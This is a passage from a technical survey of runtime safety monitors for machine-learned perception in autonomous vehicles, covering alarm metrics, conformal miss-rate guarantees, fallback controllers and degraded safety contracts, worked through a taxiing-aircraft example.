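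The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose violations occur in 1% of the calibration runs and a monitor reading is equally likely with or without a violation. Given that reading, the calibrated confidence that the assumption holds is 0.99, but if half the runs in service violate the assumption, the correct value is 0.5.

The theorems do not cover such changes, because they define calibration for a single distribution of starting states, dynamics and sensor behaviour.

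### Starting from hazards instead of assumptions

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often a system will have an accident under current conditions. It uses a bow-tie diagram with threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle, consequences on the right, and barriers along the paths between them.

For the simulated car, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles. The first barrier is the camera-based main controller, which should keep the car from approaching them too fast. If it fails, the second barrier is a radar-based emergency brake, which should prevent a collision. The collision rate is the threat rate multiplied by each barrier's probability of failure.

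In an example with invented numbers, threats occur twice a minute, the controller fails 10% of the time and the brake fails 20% of the time, so the collision rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 a minute. If blurred images raise the controller's failure probability to 40%, the rate rises to 0.16. The probability of at least one collision within a minute is 1 − e^(−rate), so it rises from about 4% to 15%.

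The barrier probabilities depend on the weather, known faults and monitor outputs. Hartsell and colleagues estimated them by simulating scenes with only one type of threat, and ran 300 simulations for one barrier. If a barrier failed in k of n scenes with a given condition, they estimated its success probability as 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2).

They estimated the effect of each condition separately and combined the results by assuming that the conditions are independent, both overall and when the barrier succeeds. This requires less data but can give probabilities above 100%. If a barrier succeeds 80% of the time overall and 95% of the time under each of two favourable conditions, the estimate for both conditions together is 0.95 × 0.95 / 0.8, or about 113%.

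A bow-tie also behaves like a formula with "or", since one working barrier is enough to prevent the accident. Hidden common causes therefore make its estimate of accident risk too low. Rain is less of a problem because the model already includes it, but a cause not reported by any sensor would still affect the estimate.

Hartsell and colleagues tested the method in 608 simulated runs, which averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. The changing estimate fit the collisions better than a constant rate fitted to the same runs, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. Over all the runs together, this difference is overwhelming evidence for the changing estimate, but the outcome of an average run is only about 5% more likely under it than under the constant rate. The method tended to overestimate the risk when it predicted more than one collision a minute.

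The risk calculation took only 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 s to 0.217 s, which is longer than two of the taxiing aircraft's frames.

The bow-tie covers only the hazards that engineers have listed. Confidence composition doesn't need such a list because, if the proof and its assumptions are complete, any cause of danger should show up as a violated assumption.

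### Networks that represent shared causes

A Bayesian network can represent dependence directly. It is a graph whose arrows show which variables influence others, with a probability table for each variable. For the aircraft, an arrow could lead from "water on the surface" to both the position error and the braking distance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls it imperative to model such dependencies in risk assessments. Engineers need joint data only for a variable and the variables that point directly to it, so the table for position error would need no data on brake wear.

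*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds such a network from a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a hazard. Its example is an object detector for automated parking. The network combines current weather, light and speed with the detector's uncertainty and the quality of its training and test data. Experts usually fill in the first probability tables, and simulations can refine them. In a simulated parking scenario, the system computes a confidence while the weather changes, but the paper gives no calibration errors, false-alarm rates or miss rates.

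It is still an open question whether engineers can quantify an overall confidence after verifying components with different techniques (*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) assigns a confidence score to each goal in the assurance case, the structured argument that a system is safe. A score below a threshold reopens the goal for review. A review could lead to a better monitor or a smaller ODD, but it would take far longer than the taxiing aircraft's 4 s, so a low score also has to trigger the fallback.

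## Measuring false alarms and misses in closed-loop operation

Testers can score an alarm against violated assumptions, perception errors or unsafe outcomes, and their choice affects whether it counts as false. Suppose dusk lowers the light to 900 lux, below the 1,000 that the taxiing aircraft's ODD requires, while the network's position error is only 0.4 m and the aircraft is close to its line. An alarm would be correct if scored against violated assumptions, but false if scored against perception errors or unsafe outcomes.

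Engineers also need different data for each standard. To score alarms against violated assumptions, they need to know the true conditions, such as the light level. For perception errors, they need the correct output for every frame. For unsafe outcomes, they need whole runs, preferably in *closed loop*, where an alarm changes what the vehicle does and therefore what its sensors record next.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

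Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three metrics that work with different standards. Engineers first choose a safety return S, which is high when no harm follows, and a mission return M, which is high when the system gets on with its job. They then average three differences over the test situations:

- **Safety gain:** S with the monitor minus S without it.
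- **Residual hazard:** S with perfect perception minus S with the monitor.
- **Availability cost:** M without the monitor minus M with it.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the harm that perception errors would cause without a monitor, so their sum is the same for every monitor.

If the output for each image counts as either correct or wrong, the safety gain is the share of all images with a wrong output and an alarm. The residual hazard is the share with a wrong output and no alarm, and the availability cost is the share with a correct output and an alarm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same metrics to evaluate a fuzzy-logic monitor for a car's perception.

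A monitor can have a positive safety gain without being able to recognise errors. In one experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor that used a photo classifier's internal features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore raised an alarm on 22.8% of the images, and about 32.5% of those alarms coincided with errors. But the classifier was wrong on 32.5% of all images, so rejecting the same number at random would have worked equally well.

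Judging a monitor by a different standard can also change its rating. Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with an object detector. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and noise. A monitor checked the image contrast and the consistency of detections between frames, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

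| Scored against | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, over whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches three-quarters of the errors with few false alarms by the first standard, but by the second it prevents only half of the accidents and removes 80% of the driving time. So much driving time is lost because a single false alarm ends the run, and all the remaining frames count as lost. If false alarms came independently on 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames.

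The accident figures are consistent with eight accidents in the 53 runs, of which the monitor prevented four. With so few accidents, the true share of preventable ones could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The simulated car stopped instantly, so the test did not measure whether an alarm would leave a real car enough time to brake.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied these metrics to their runway detector in 2026, scoring alarms against perception errors. They used synthetic landing images from a public dataset and defined the ODD mainly by a cone of permitted positions and attitudes on the approach. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) were inside that cone, and they removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the monitors that learn from training data would have treated these out-of-ODD images as familiar.

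The nominal test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that were new to the detector. An output counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. The usual threshold is 50%.

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. This is slightly inconsistent with the published recall of 78.1%, which implies errors on at least 21.9% because each image contains exactly one runway.

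The ODD monitor compared the recorded position and attitude with the cone. The OOD monitor checked four image properties, such as brightness and entropy, and the model-scope monitor drew boxes around the detector's logits. The last column follows from the published figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarms that coincide with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
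| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5% of images, but they wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images, on which the detector was correct. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

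The monitors halved the hazard largely because they rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have cut the hazard to 12.0%. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted. With the model-scope monitor alone, the error rate on accepted images was 18.1%, and only 10.6% of the images were rejected.

Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary because their combined gains nearly match the sum of their individual gains. For all three monitors together, however, the measured gain is 0.097, while the individual gains sum to 0.127. If their catches were statistically independent, the combined gain would have been about 0.102, so they overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

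The share of the ODD monitor's alarms that were false depends on the scoring standard. The monitor compared exact recorded values with the limits that define the cone, so every alarm correctly reported a violation of those limits. Scored against perception errors, 78% of the same alarms were false. The first figure is relevant to deciding whether the proof still applies, and the second to deciding whether to trust the detected runway.

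In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not react. The table shows five of the 15 cases, with all figures as percentages of all images:

| Corruption | Detector wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: correct outputs rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors caught | Model-scope monitor: correct outputs rejected |
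|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Dense fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Medium noise | 60.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 3.7 | 14.6 |

Under medium defocus blur and noise, the OOD monitor caught every error because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable since these corruptions are rare in practice. Frosted blur is more worrying because the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of those errors.

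The model-scope monitor's alarms became misleading under medium noise. The detector was wrong on 60% of the images, but only about 20% of the alarms coincided with an error, so errors were less likely when the monitor raised an alarm. This is probably because noise often hides the runway completely, and the monitor cannot check a runway that the detector does not report.

### From frames to hours

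Even a low false-alarm rate per image can add up to many wrongly flagged frames over an hour of operation. At 10 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of frames does so 36 times an hour.

The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If flags were independent, three in a row would occur by chance only about once in 28,000 hours. But if glare causes them in bursts of six, the 36 flagged frames per hour form six bursts, and each burst raises an alarm under a three-frame rule. Requiring seven in a row would prevent these alarms, but it would use at least 0.7 s of the 4 s delay budget and still raise an alarm for glare that lasted 0.8 s.

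Per-frame miss rates are just as ambiguous. A monitor that flags 95% of the frames during violations might skip a few frames in every violation and still raise an alarm within the delay budget each time. It might also flag every frame in 95% of violations and none in the rest. It misses whole violations only in the second case, so engineers need to count violation episodes, and an alarm should count as a detection only if it comes within the delay budget.

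An alarm's usefulness also depends on how rare violations are. Suppose one violation occurs per 1,000 hours, the monitor detects 95% of them, and it raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 1,000 hours, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Perfect detection would hardly change this percentage, but reducing false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would raise it to 49%. The monitor would still miss one violation per 20,000 hours.

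### How many violations a test needs

The miss rate is also hard to measure because violations are rare. If a monitor detects all of 300 independent violation episodes, its miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. One miss among the 300 raises that bound to about 1.6%. In general, as with the error-free frames earlier, n episodes without a miss give a bound of about 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a miss.

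At one violation per 1,000 hours, observing 300 violations would take 300,000 hours of operation. Engineers therefore have to stage violations on a test site or in a simulator, and the bound on the miss rate then applies only to violations like the staged ones. Three hundred passes over the same wet patch in one afternoon are also far from independent trials. False alarms are easier to measure, because 300 hours without one show with 95% confidence that they occur at most once per 100 hours on average.

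In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) asked whether a warning system can be guaranteed to miss at most 5% of dangers when engineers have only about 30 examples of danger. They use the examples to set the warning threshold, because testing a finished monitor on them is not enough. A monitor that detects all 30 could still have a miss rate as high as 9.5%, and showing a rate of 5% would require 59 detections without a miss.

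The method needs a score that is higher when the predicted future looks safer, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. With 30 unsafe examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor raises no alarm only if the new situation scores higher than all 30. If the new situation is unsafe and comes from the same distribution as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 ranks, so the probability of a miss is 1 in 31, or 3.2%. This works with any score, and about 1/ε examples are enough for a miss rate of ε.

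The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, as with other conformal methods, which is why so few examples are enough. For about 21% of these sets, the resulting monitor misses more than 5% of unsafe situations. The guarantee also applies to each situation separately, so several misses can occur together. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet than for an individual driver.

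The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. In a test on robotic grasping, a target miss rate of 5% led to false alarms on 11% of successful grasps, and raising the target to 10% reduced false alarms to 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%.

They also prove that, for monitors that rely only on the ranking of scores, guaranteeing a miss rate of ε from T unsafe examples requires a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With 30 examples and a required miss rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate is at least 69%. If the required miss rate is very low and there are too few examples, the monitor will therefore raise an alarm almost all the time.

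On recorded driving data, 50 to 70 unsafe examples were enough to keep the miss rate close to its target, with false alarms well below 1% on one dataset. The tests counted an example as unsafe if another road user came too close, even if no collision followed. The recorded drivers received no warnings from the system, so the tests could not show how drivers would react to them.

### What an intervention hides

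Suppose an alarm sounds when the taxiing aircraft is 6 m from the centreline, and the aircraft brakes safely to a stop. The alarm may have prevented the aircraft from reaching the 10 m limit, or the controller may have been about to steer back. The recorded run is the same in both cases. If engineers count every safe stop as a success, the monitor seems to have no false alarms. If they count an alarm as correct only when an unsafe outcome follows, a monitor that prevents every accident seems to raise only false alarms.

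In a simulator, engineers can replay the same scenario with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends evaluating monitors within the whole system and cites a simulation study of aircraft taxiing by Cofer and colleagues. Outside a simulator, engineers can let the monitor record its alarms without acting on them, as in the DLR flight test. They can then see the true outcome, but only the first alarm in each run is easy to interpret, because after that alarm the vehicle continues into situations it would not have reached if it had been stopped.

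Interventions also change how often each condition appears in the monitor's input. Suppose harmless shadows cover 10% of a taxiway and trigger an alarm on every frame. If the aircraft keeps a constant speed, the monitor flags 10% of frames. If the aircraft halves its speed during alarms, crossing the shadows takes twice as long and the share of flagged frames rises to 18%, although neither the monitor nor the taxiway has changed. Counting false alarms per kilometre avoids this problem.

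A monitor that stops the aircraft before every wet patch produces records with almost no wet taxiing, so engineers cannot use them to measure how often the network fails on wet surfaces. Luo and colleagues list the effect of warnings on the data as future work.

### Drones, robot arms and simulated cars

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) dealt with both correlated frames and hidden outcomes in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. They count each run once. An alarm at any time before a failure is a detection, and any alarm during a run that would have succeeded is a false alarm. Frames within a run can then be correlated to any degree, provided the runs are independent.

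The failure predictor is a neural network with randomly drawn weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training runs, its average error rate on new runs is at most

error rate on the training runs + √((D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N),

where N is the number of training runs and D measures how far training moved the distribution of the weights from its starting point. With 10,000 runs and δ = 0.01, the second term is at least 2.2 percentage points, even if D is zero.

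They tested the method on a small drone that flies between obstacles. The drone needs about 0.5 s to stop, so the predictor has to raise its alarm 10 frames before a crash. One setting placed the obstacles at random, and a harder one hid some of them behind others. The error rate in the table is the share of runs with either a false alarm or a miss:

| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
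| Runs that fail without the predictor, in simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed limit on the error rate | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Error rate in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Real flights: correct alarms | 2 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Real flights: false alarms | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Real flights: misses | 0 | 0 |

Whenever an alarm stopped a real flight, the team repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. This is practical for a small drone among fixed obstacles, but not for an aircraft with passengers. The predictor caught all 11 failures in the two settings, but this is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because the true rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence.

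In a second test, a robot arm grasped mugs and continued after each alarm, so the outcome of every trial was observed. In one setting with 30 trials, the predictor raised six correct alarms and three false ones and missed one failure. Its error rate was 13.3%, just above the guaranteed limit of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the small number of trials.

When failures are rare, a predictor can miss all of them and still have a low total error rate, as can a monitor learned from simulation. Farid and colleagues therefore also derive bounds that weight misses and false alarms separately.

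Many driving studies compare alarms with crashes but don't let the alarms affect the driving. An early one, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), introduced SelfOracle, which raises an alarm when an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image poorly. The test used 72 simulated drives with three driving networks in normal conditions, at night and in bad weather. An alarm counted as correct if it occurred within a window of about 3 s that ended more than 4 s before the car crashed or left the road.

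The best-known version of SelfOracle, which uses a variational autoencoder, detected 405 of 526 failures (77%) with its threshold set for 5% false alarms. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of safe windows in normal conditions and 11.9% in altered conditions, where 28% of its alarms were correct. If the 3 s windows are consecutive, a 4.6% rate means about 55 false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold cut this to about two an hour but reduced detection to 56% of failures.

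*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) retested SelfOracle on 265 simulated failures. It also tested ThirdEye, which uses heatmaps of the driving network, and ensembles of driving networks, which raise an alarm when their members disagree:

| Method | Failures detected 1 s ahead | Failures detected 3 s ahead | Alarms that were correct, 3 s ahead |
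|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 84% | 71% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 84% | 89% |

The 3 s results matter more, because earlier work in the same simulator found this to be enough time to avoid a failure at 30 mph. SelfOracle's share of correct alarms is much higher than in 2019, partly because the two studies used different failures and different windows. None of these percentages would carry over to ordinary traffic, where failures are much rarer than in the tests.

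In some work from 2026, the monitor can intervene. The frozen-image trials in *ActFovea* tested only for misses of one fault; counting false stops also requires normal runs. In the driving simulations by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, the monitor switched controllers while the car was moving, so the success rates reflect missed dangers, late switches and unnecessary switches. But a success rate alone does not show whether a lane-keeping run failed because the monitor switched too late or because the fail-safe controller could not keep the car in its lane.

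## What the proof still guarantees after an alarm

Suppose an alarm indicates that the taxiway is wet. Under the taxiing network's contract, if the surface is dry and the other operating conditions hold, the position error is at most 1 m. As *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) points out, such an implication stays true when its assumption fails, but it no longer limits the error, which could be 0.2 m or 20 m.

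Once an assumption fails, the proof no longer guarantees safety. The run can still end safely, and the framework of Ruchkin and colleagues includes an upper bound on how likely that is. To guarantee safety after a violation, engineers need a second proof that doesn't use the failed assumption.

### Before the violation, before the alarm and after it

A violation and its alarm divide a run into three intervals:

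- **Before the violation:** The original proof applies. The aircraft is within 5 m of the centreline.
- **From the violation to the alarm:** The controller is still steering by the network's estimates, which could now be anything. The original proof provides only the starting point, a position within 5 m.
- **After the alarm:** The fallback is in control. Its proof holds only if it takes over in a state it can handle.

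To cover the middle interval, engineers compute a worst-case *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could reach if the broken assumption placed no limit on its behaviour. For the aircraft, the heading limiter limits sideways speed to 1 m/s, so t seconds after the violation this set extends to 5 + t metres from the line. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback keeps the system safe. Braking on a dry surface adds up to 1 m of drift, so this set ends at 9 m for an aircraft heading outwards as steeply as the limiter allows. The middle interval is safe if the reachable set is still inside the recoverable set when the fallback takes over, which again gives a limit of 4 s.

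In general, let K be the region that the proof guarantees before the violation, and R the recoverable set. The delay budget is the longest time t for which

Reach(K, t) ⊆ R,

where Reach(K, t) contains all states reachable from K within t without using the broken assumption.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned controllers for mobile networks, says that people often confuse the recoverable set with the safe set. An aircraft 9.5 m from the line and heading steeply outwards is still inside its 10 m limit, but it would reach 10.5 m even if it braked. An alarm that first sounds at that point is too late to keep the aircraft within the limit, however accurate the monitor is.

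*RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for simulated robots, emphasises that changing the recovery controller or deadline can change which states are recoverable. An alarm that works with one recovery controller can therefore become useless if the controller is replaced.

### Braking on ice

The 4 s budget assumes that the fallback can brake at 2.5 m/s², which requires a dry surface. If the alarm indicates ice, that assumption has probably failed too. At 0.5 m/s², stopping from 5 m/s takes 10 s and 25 m, of which up to 5 m is sideways. This uses up the whole margin, so the budget is zero.

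| Deceleration available | Speed | Time to stop | Sideways drift while braking | Delay budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s | 2 s | 1 m | 40 frames |
| 1 m/s² | 5 m/s | 5 s | 2.5 m | 25 frames |
| 0.5 m/s² | 5 m/s | 10 s | 5 m | 0 |
| 0.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s | 5 s | 1.25 m | 75 frames |

The last row suggests slowing down as a remedy, but the aircraft has to do this before it reaches the ice, where it lacks the grip to slow down. A rule could limit the speed to 2.5 m/s whenever the temperature makes ice possible.

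Even these figures may be optimistic, because the limiter controls where the nose points and a sliding aircraft can move in another direction. A sound calculation for ice would also need a limit on sliding.

*SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot's planner one model of the robot's dynamics for normal operation and another for recovery. It uses the recovery model to compute a function V of the robot's state. In theory, V is zero or negative exactly when the robot can reach a recovery target within a time limit, while avoiding forbidden states, despite any disturbance within stated bounds. The planner rejects plans that pass through states where V is positive.

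If the dynamics or the disturbance bounds change, V must be recomputed. The taxiing aircraft could store separate solutions for dry, wet and icy surfaces, and use the icy one whenever its monitors cannot rule out ice. But the grid used to compute V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Srirangam and colleagues also acknowledge that, without a bound on the numerical error, the check does not certify the physical system.

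### A verified backup controller

The *Simplex architecture* combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified one, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to safely test new controllers and update control software on critical systems.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, turned this design into a programming framework for robots, with a theorem about when the switching is safe. The decision module runs once every Δ seconds. It hands control to the safe controller if *any* sequence of commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ, and hands it back once the system is in a smaller "safer" set. The theorem guarantees that the system never leaves the safe set, provided that it starts in a suitable state and three conditions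 hold:

- Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds.
- From any state in the safe set, the safe controller keeps the system there forever.
- From any state in the safer set, no commands can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The module looks two periods ahead because its next check is one period away and the safe controller may need another period to act. The proof covers every possible command, so the high-performance controller can be a neural network with no proven properties.

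The module needs to know the system's state, and Desai and colleagues assume that the state estimates are accurate within known bounds. Their theorem therefore protects against bad commands but not against a false position. In the taxiing example with Δ = 0.1 s, the aircraft can drift 0.2 m in two periods, so at the steepest heading the module must switch at 8.8 m to stay within the recoverable 9 m. If it reads the position from a satellite receiver that is accurate to 1 m, it must switch at a reading of 7.8 m. If it uses the network's estimate instead, and that estimate stays at 0 m, it never switches.

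The backup should not share the main system's weaknesses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex architecture to perception, warns that duplicated computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. It recommends different algorithms or sensors.

One fallback may not suit every situation. Baumeister and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft whose monitor can make it brake during take-off, open a parachute in cruise flight, or abandon a landing and climb away to try again. Opening the parachute during a landing approach would be dangerous, so they prove that the monitor never activates two of these recoveries at once. The proof assumes that speed readings stay within known limits and that the aircraft never lands outside its permitted airspace.

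### Planning so that a fallback always exists

A backup controller is useful only if the system is in the controller's recoverable set when the alarm comes. A drone above a busy road, for example, cannot land safely. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore changes the normal plan so that a safe fallback always exists.

They define a *recovery set*, a set of safe states in which the robot can remain indefinitely without its learned perception. For a drone it might be all landed positions away from the road, and for a taxiing aircraft all stopped positions on the taxiway. The planner repeats these steps at every time step:

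1. It computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command.
2. It accepts them only if the fallback plan reaches the recovery set safely for every allowed disturbance and every perception error within a stated bound.
3. It carries out the first command. If an alarm comes at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan, which uses only measurements that remain reliable.

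In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. The planner kept a near-side landing site available, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a fallback that reached the far side. Another planner, which looked for a fallback only after a fault occurred, had to crash-land on the road.

The paper's first theorem guarantees safety at all times if the planner finds a solution at the start, no alarm sounds at the first step, and the perception error stays within its bound at every step before the alarm. The alarm must therefore come no later than the first bad estimate. To allow a delay of several frames, the fallback plan would have to work even after several frames of arbitrary steering. The theorem also assumes known dynamics with bounded disturbances, so it covers rain that weakens the brakes only if the model includes the weaker braking.

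Their second theorem includes the monitor's misses. They adapt the calibration method of Luo and colleagues, and use only the first frame with an excessive error from each calibration run. The runs are independent, so correlation between frames within a run does no harm. The probability that a whole run is safe is then at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − d,

where δ is a chosen risk, n is the number of calibration runs in which perception failed, and d is the total variation distance between calibration and service conditions at that first bad frame. With 99 such runs, δ = 0.04 and unchanged conditions, at least 95% of runs are safe. The bound gets worse by exactly as much as d grows, and engineers generally cannot measure d in advance.

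Sinha and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft taxiing. They trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centreline, position errors of up to 1.3 m were acceptable, and the fallback was braking to a stop. They calibrated the method on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed below its guaranteed limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms about perception errors, even when the allowed miss rate was 5%. When the allowed miss rate was 10%, no aircraft went beyond the 6 m limit. More than 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed.

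### Weaker contracts

A system often doesn't need to stop when an assumption is violated. Engineers can prove a series of contracts, each of which assumes less and guarantees less than the one before. After a violation, the system relies on the strongest contract whose assumption still holds.

Suppose the taxiing controller turns back towards the centreline whenever the estimate is more than 4 m from it. If the position error is at most e metres and the aircraft is more than 4 + e metres out, every estimate is more than 4 m out on the same side, so the controller turns back. Ignoring the distance needed to turn, the aircraft stays within 4 + e metres:

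| Position error at most | Aircraft stays within |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 m |
| 3 m | 7 m |
| 5 m | 9 m |

An error of 3 m breaks the original contract, but the second row still keeps the aircraft well inside its 10 m limit.

The second row is also easier to check. A pass on the satellite comparison shows that the camera error is at most 3 m, though it cannot confirm the 1 m bound. As long as the comparison passes on every frame, the aircraft is within 7 m. If the aircraft brakes on a dry surface when the comparison first fails, it stays within about 8 m. This argument needs no limit on undetected drift, but it depends completely on the satellite receiver.

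*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) describes how to compute which deviations from the expected environment a system tolerates. These deviations depend on the property, since a more critical property can still hold under a deviation that violates a less critical one. For the aircraft, "stays on the taxiway" can still hold under an error that violates "stays within 5 m".

The formula 4 + e is also an example of a guarantee that degrades in proportion to the violation. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) expresses a similar idea with five truth values instead of two. For "always dry", they are, from best to worst:

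1. Every frame is dry.
2. Only finitely many frames are wet.
3. Dry and wet frames both keep recurring.
4. Only finitely many frames are dry, but at least one is.
5. No frame is dry.

*Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) requires a robust system's guarantee to have a truth value at least as good as its assumption's. In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012), Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues built a tool that constructs systems with a related property: finitely many violations of the assumption cause only finitely many violations of the guarantee. The tool treats the specification as a game against the environment and uses a winning strategy as the system.

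A limit on how often the guarantee is violated can be enough for a server that drops a few requests during a fault. It is too weak for a taxiing aircraft, because one that leaves the taxiway for two seconds has violated its guarantee on only 20 frames. Physical safety also requires a limit on the size of the deviation, such as 4 + e metres.

### Stopping in a minimal-risk condition

When no contract for continued operation applies, a driverless vehicle must reach a *minimal-risk condition*, a stable state with as little danger as the circumstances allow. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguish continued driving with reduced capability from a manoeuvre that only brings the vehicle to this condition. Designers need to choose between them early because the choice determines which sensors, computers and actuators must survive a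 fault. If the aircraft loses its camera, it needs another source of position to continue taxiing, whereas stopping requires brakes, a heading reference and enough room.

The remaining sensors must also cover the right area. A car that pulls over has to detect what is beside and behind it, so a working front camera is not enough. Ferreira and Fallahi therefore check coverage by direction, although they have applied their method only to a hypothetical vehicle.

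Stopping usually relies on a simple theorem that a stopped vehicle stays where it is if the brakes hold. Sinha and colleagues use stopped aircraft as their recovery set on this basis. But the theorem doesn't prove that the stopping place is safe. If the taxiing aircraft stops where its route crosses an active runway, another aircraft could hit it. The recovery set should exclude such places, and the planner should let the aircraft enter the crossing only when it can leave without the camera.

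### Which other guarantees survive

An alarm about one assumption affects every guarantee whose proof uses it. To find them, engineers mark the guarantees that rely on the assumption directly, then those that rely on a marked guarantee, and so on until nothing new appears. For the taxiing aircraft:

| Flagged assumption | Guarantees that lose their support | Examples of what still holds |
|---|---|---|
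| Daylight | 1 m error bound, 5 m position bound | Braking distance, 4 s budget |
| Dry surface | 1 m error bound, 5 m position bound, braking distance, 4 s budget | Satellite accuracy |
| Brake performance | Braking distance, 4 s budget | 1 m error bound, 5 m position bound |
| Heading limiter | 4 s budget, verdicts of the jump check | 1 m error bound, satellite comparison |

The second row is the worst case because perception and the fallback depend on the same assumption. A flagged assumption can also undermine a monitor, as in the last row, where the jump check uses the limiter's cap to decide which jumps are possible.

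A guarantee is still supported if another proof establishes it without the flagged assumption. The table of dependencies must be complete, because a missing dependency could leave a guarantee marked as valid when it is not.

Programs can do this tracing. In the specification language used by Baumeister and colleagues, identifiers link each assumption to the assertions that depend on it. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, apply the idea to assumed failure rates. Each contract lists the parts of the fault tree and safety argument to revisit if a component fails more often than its proof allows. In their example of an automated factory vehicle, the control system's failure rate could rise about 8.5-fold before exceeding that limit. Such a check takes many hours of operation, so it helps to maintain the safety case but cannot trigger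 braking.

Design can limit how far a failure spreads. Desai and colleagues prove that if several protected modules control separate outputs, and each satisfies its own safety condition, the combined system satisfies all of them. A faulty route planner then cannot invalidate the guarantee about the battery, although a faulty position estimate still could if several modules rely on it.

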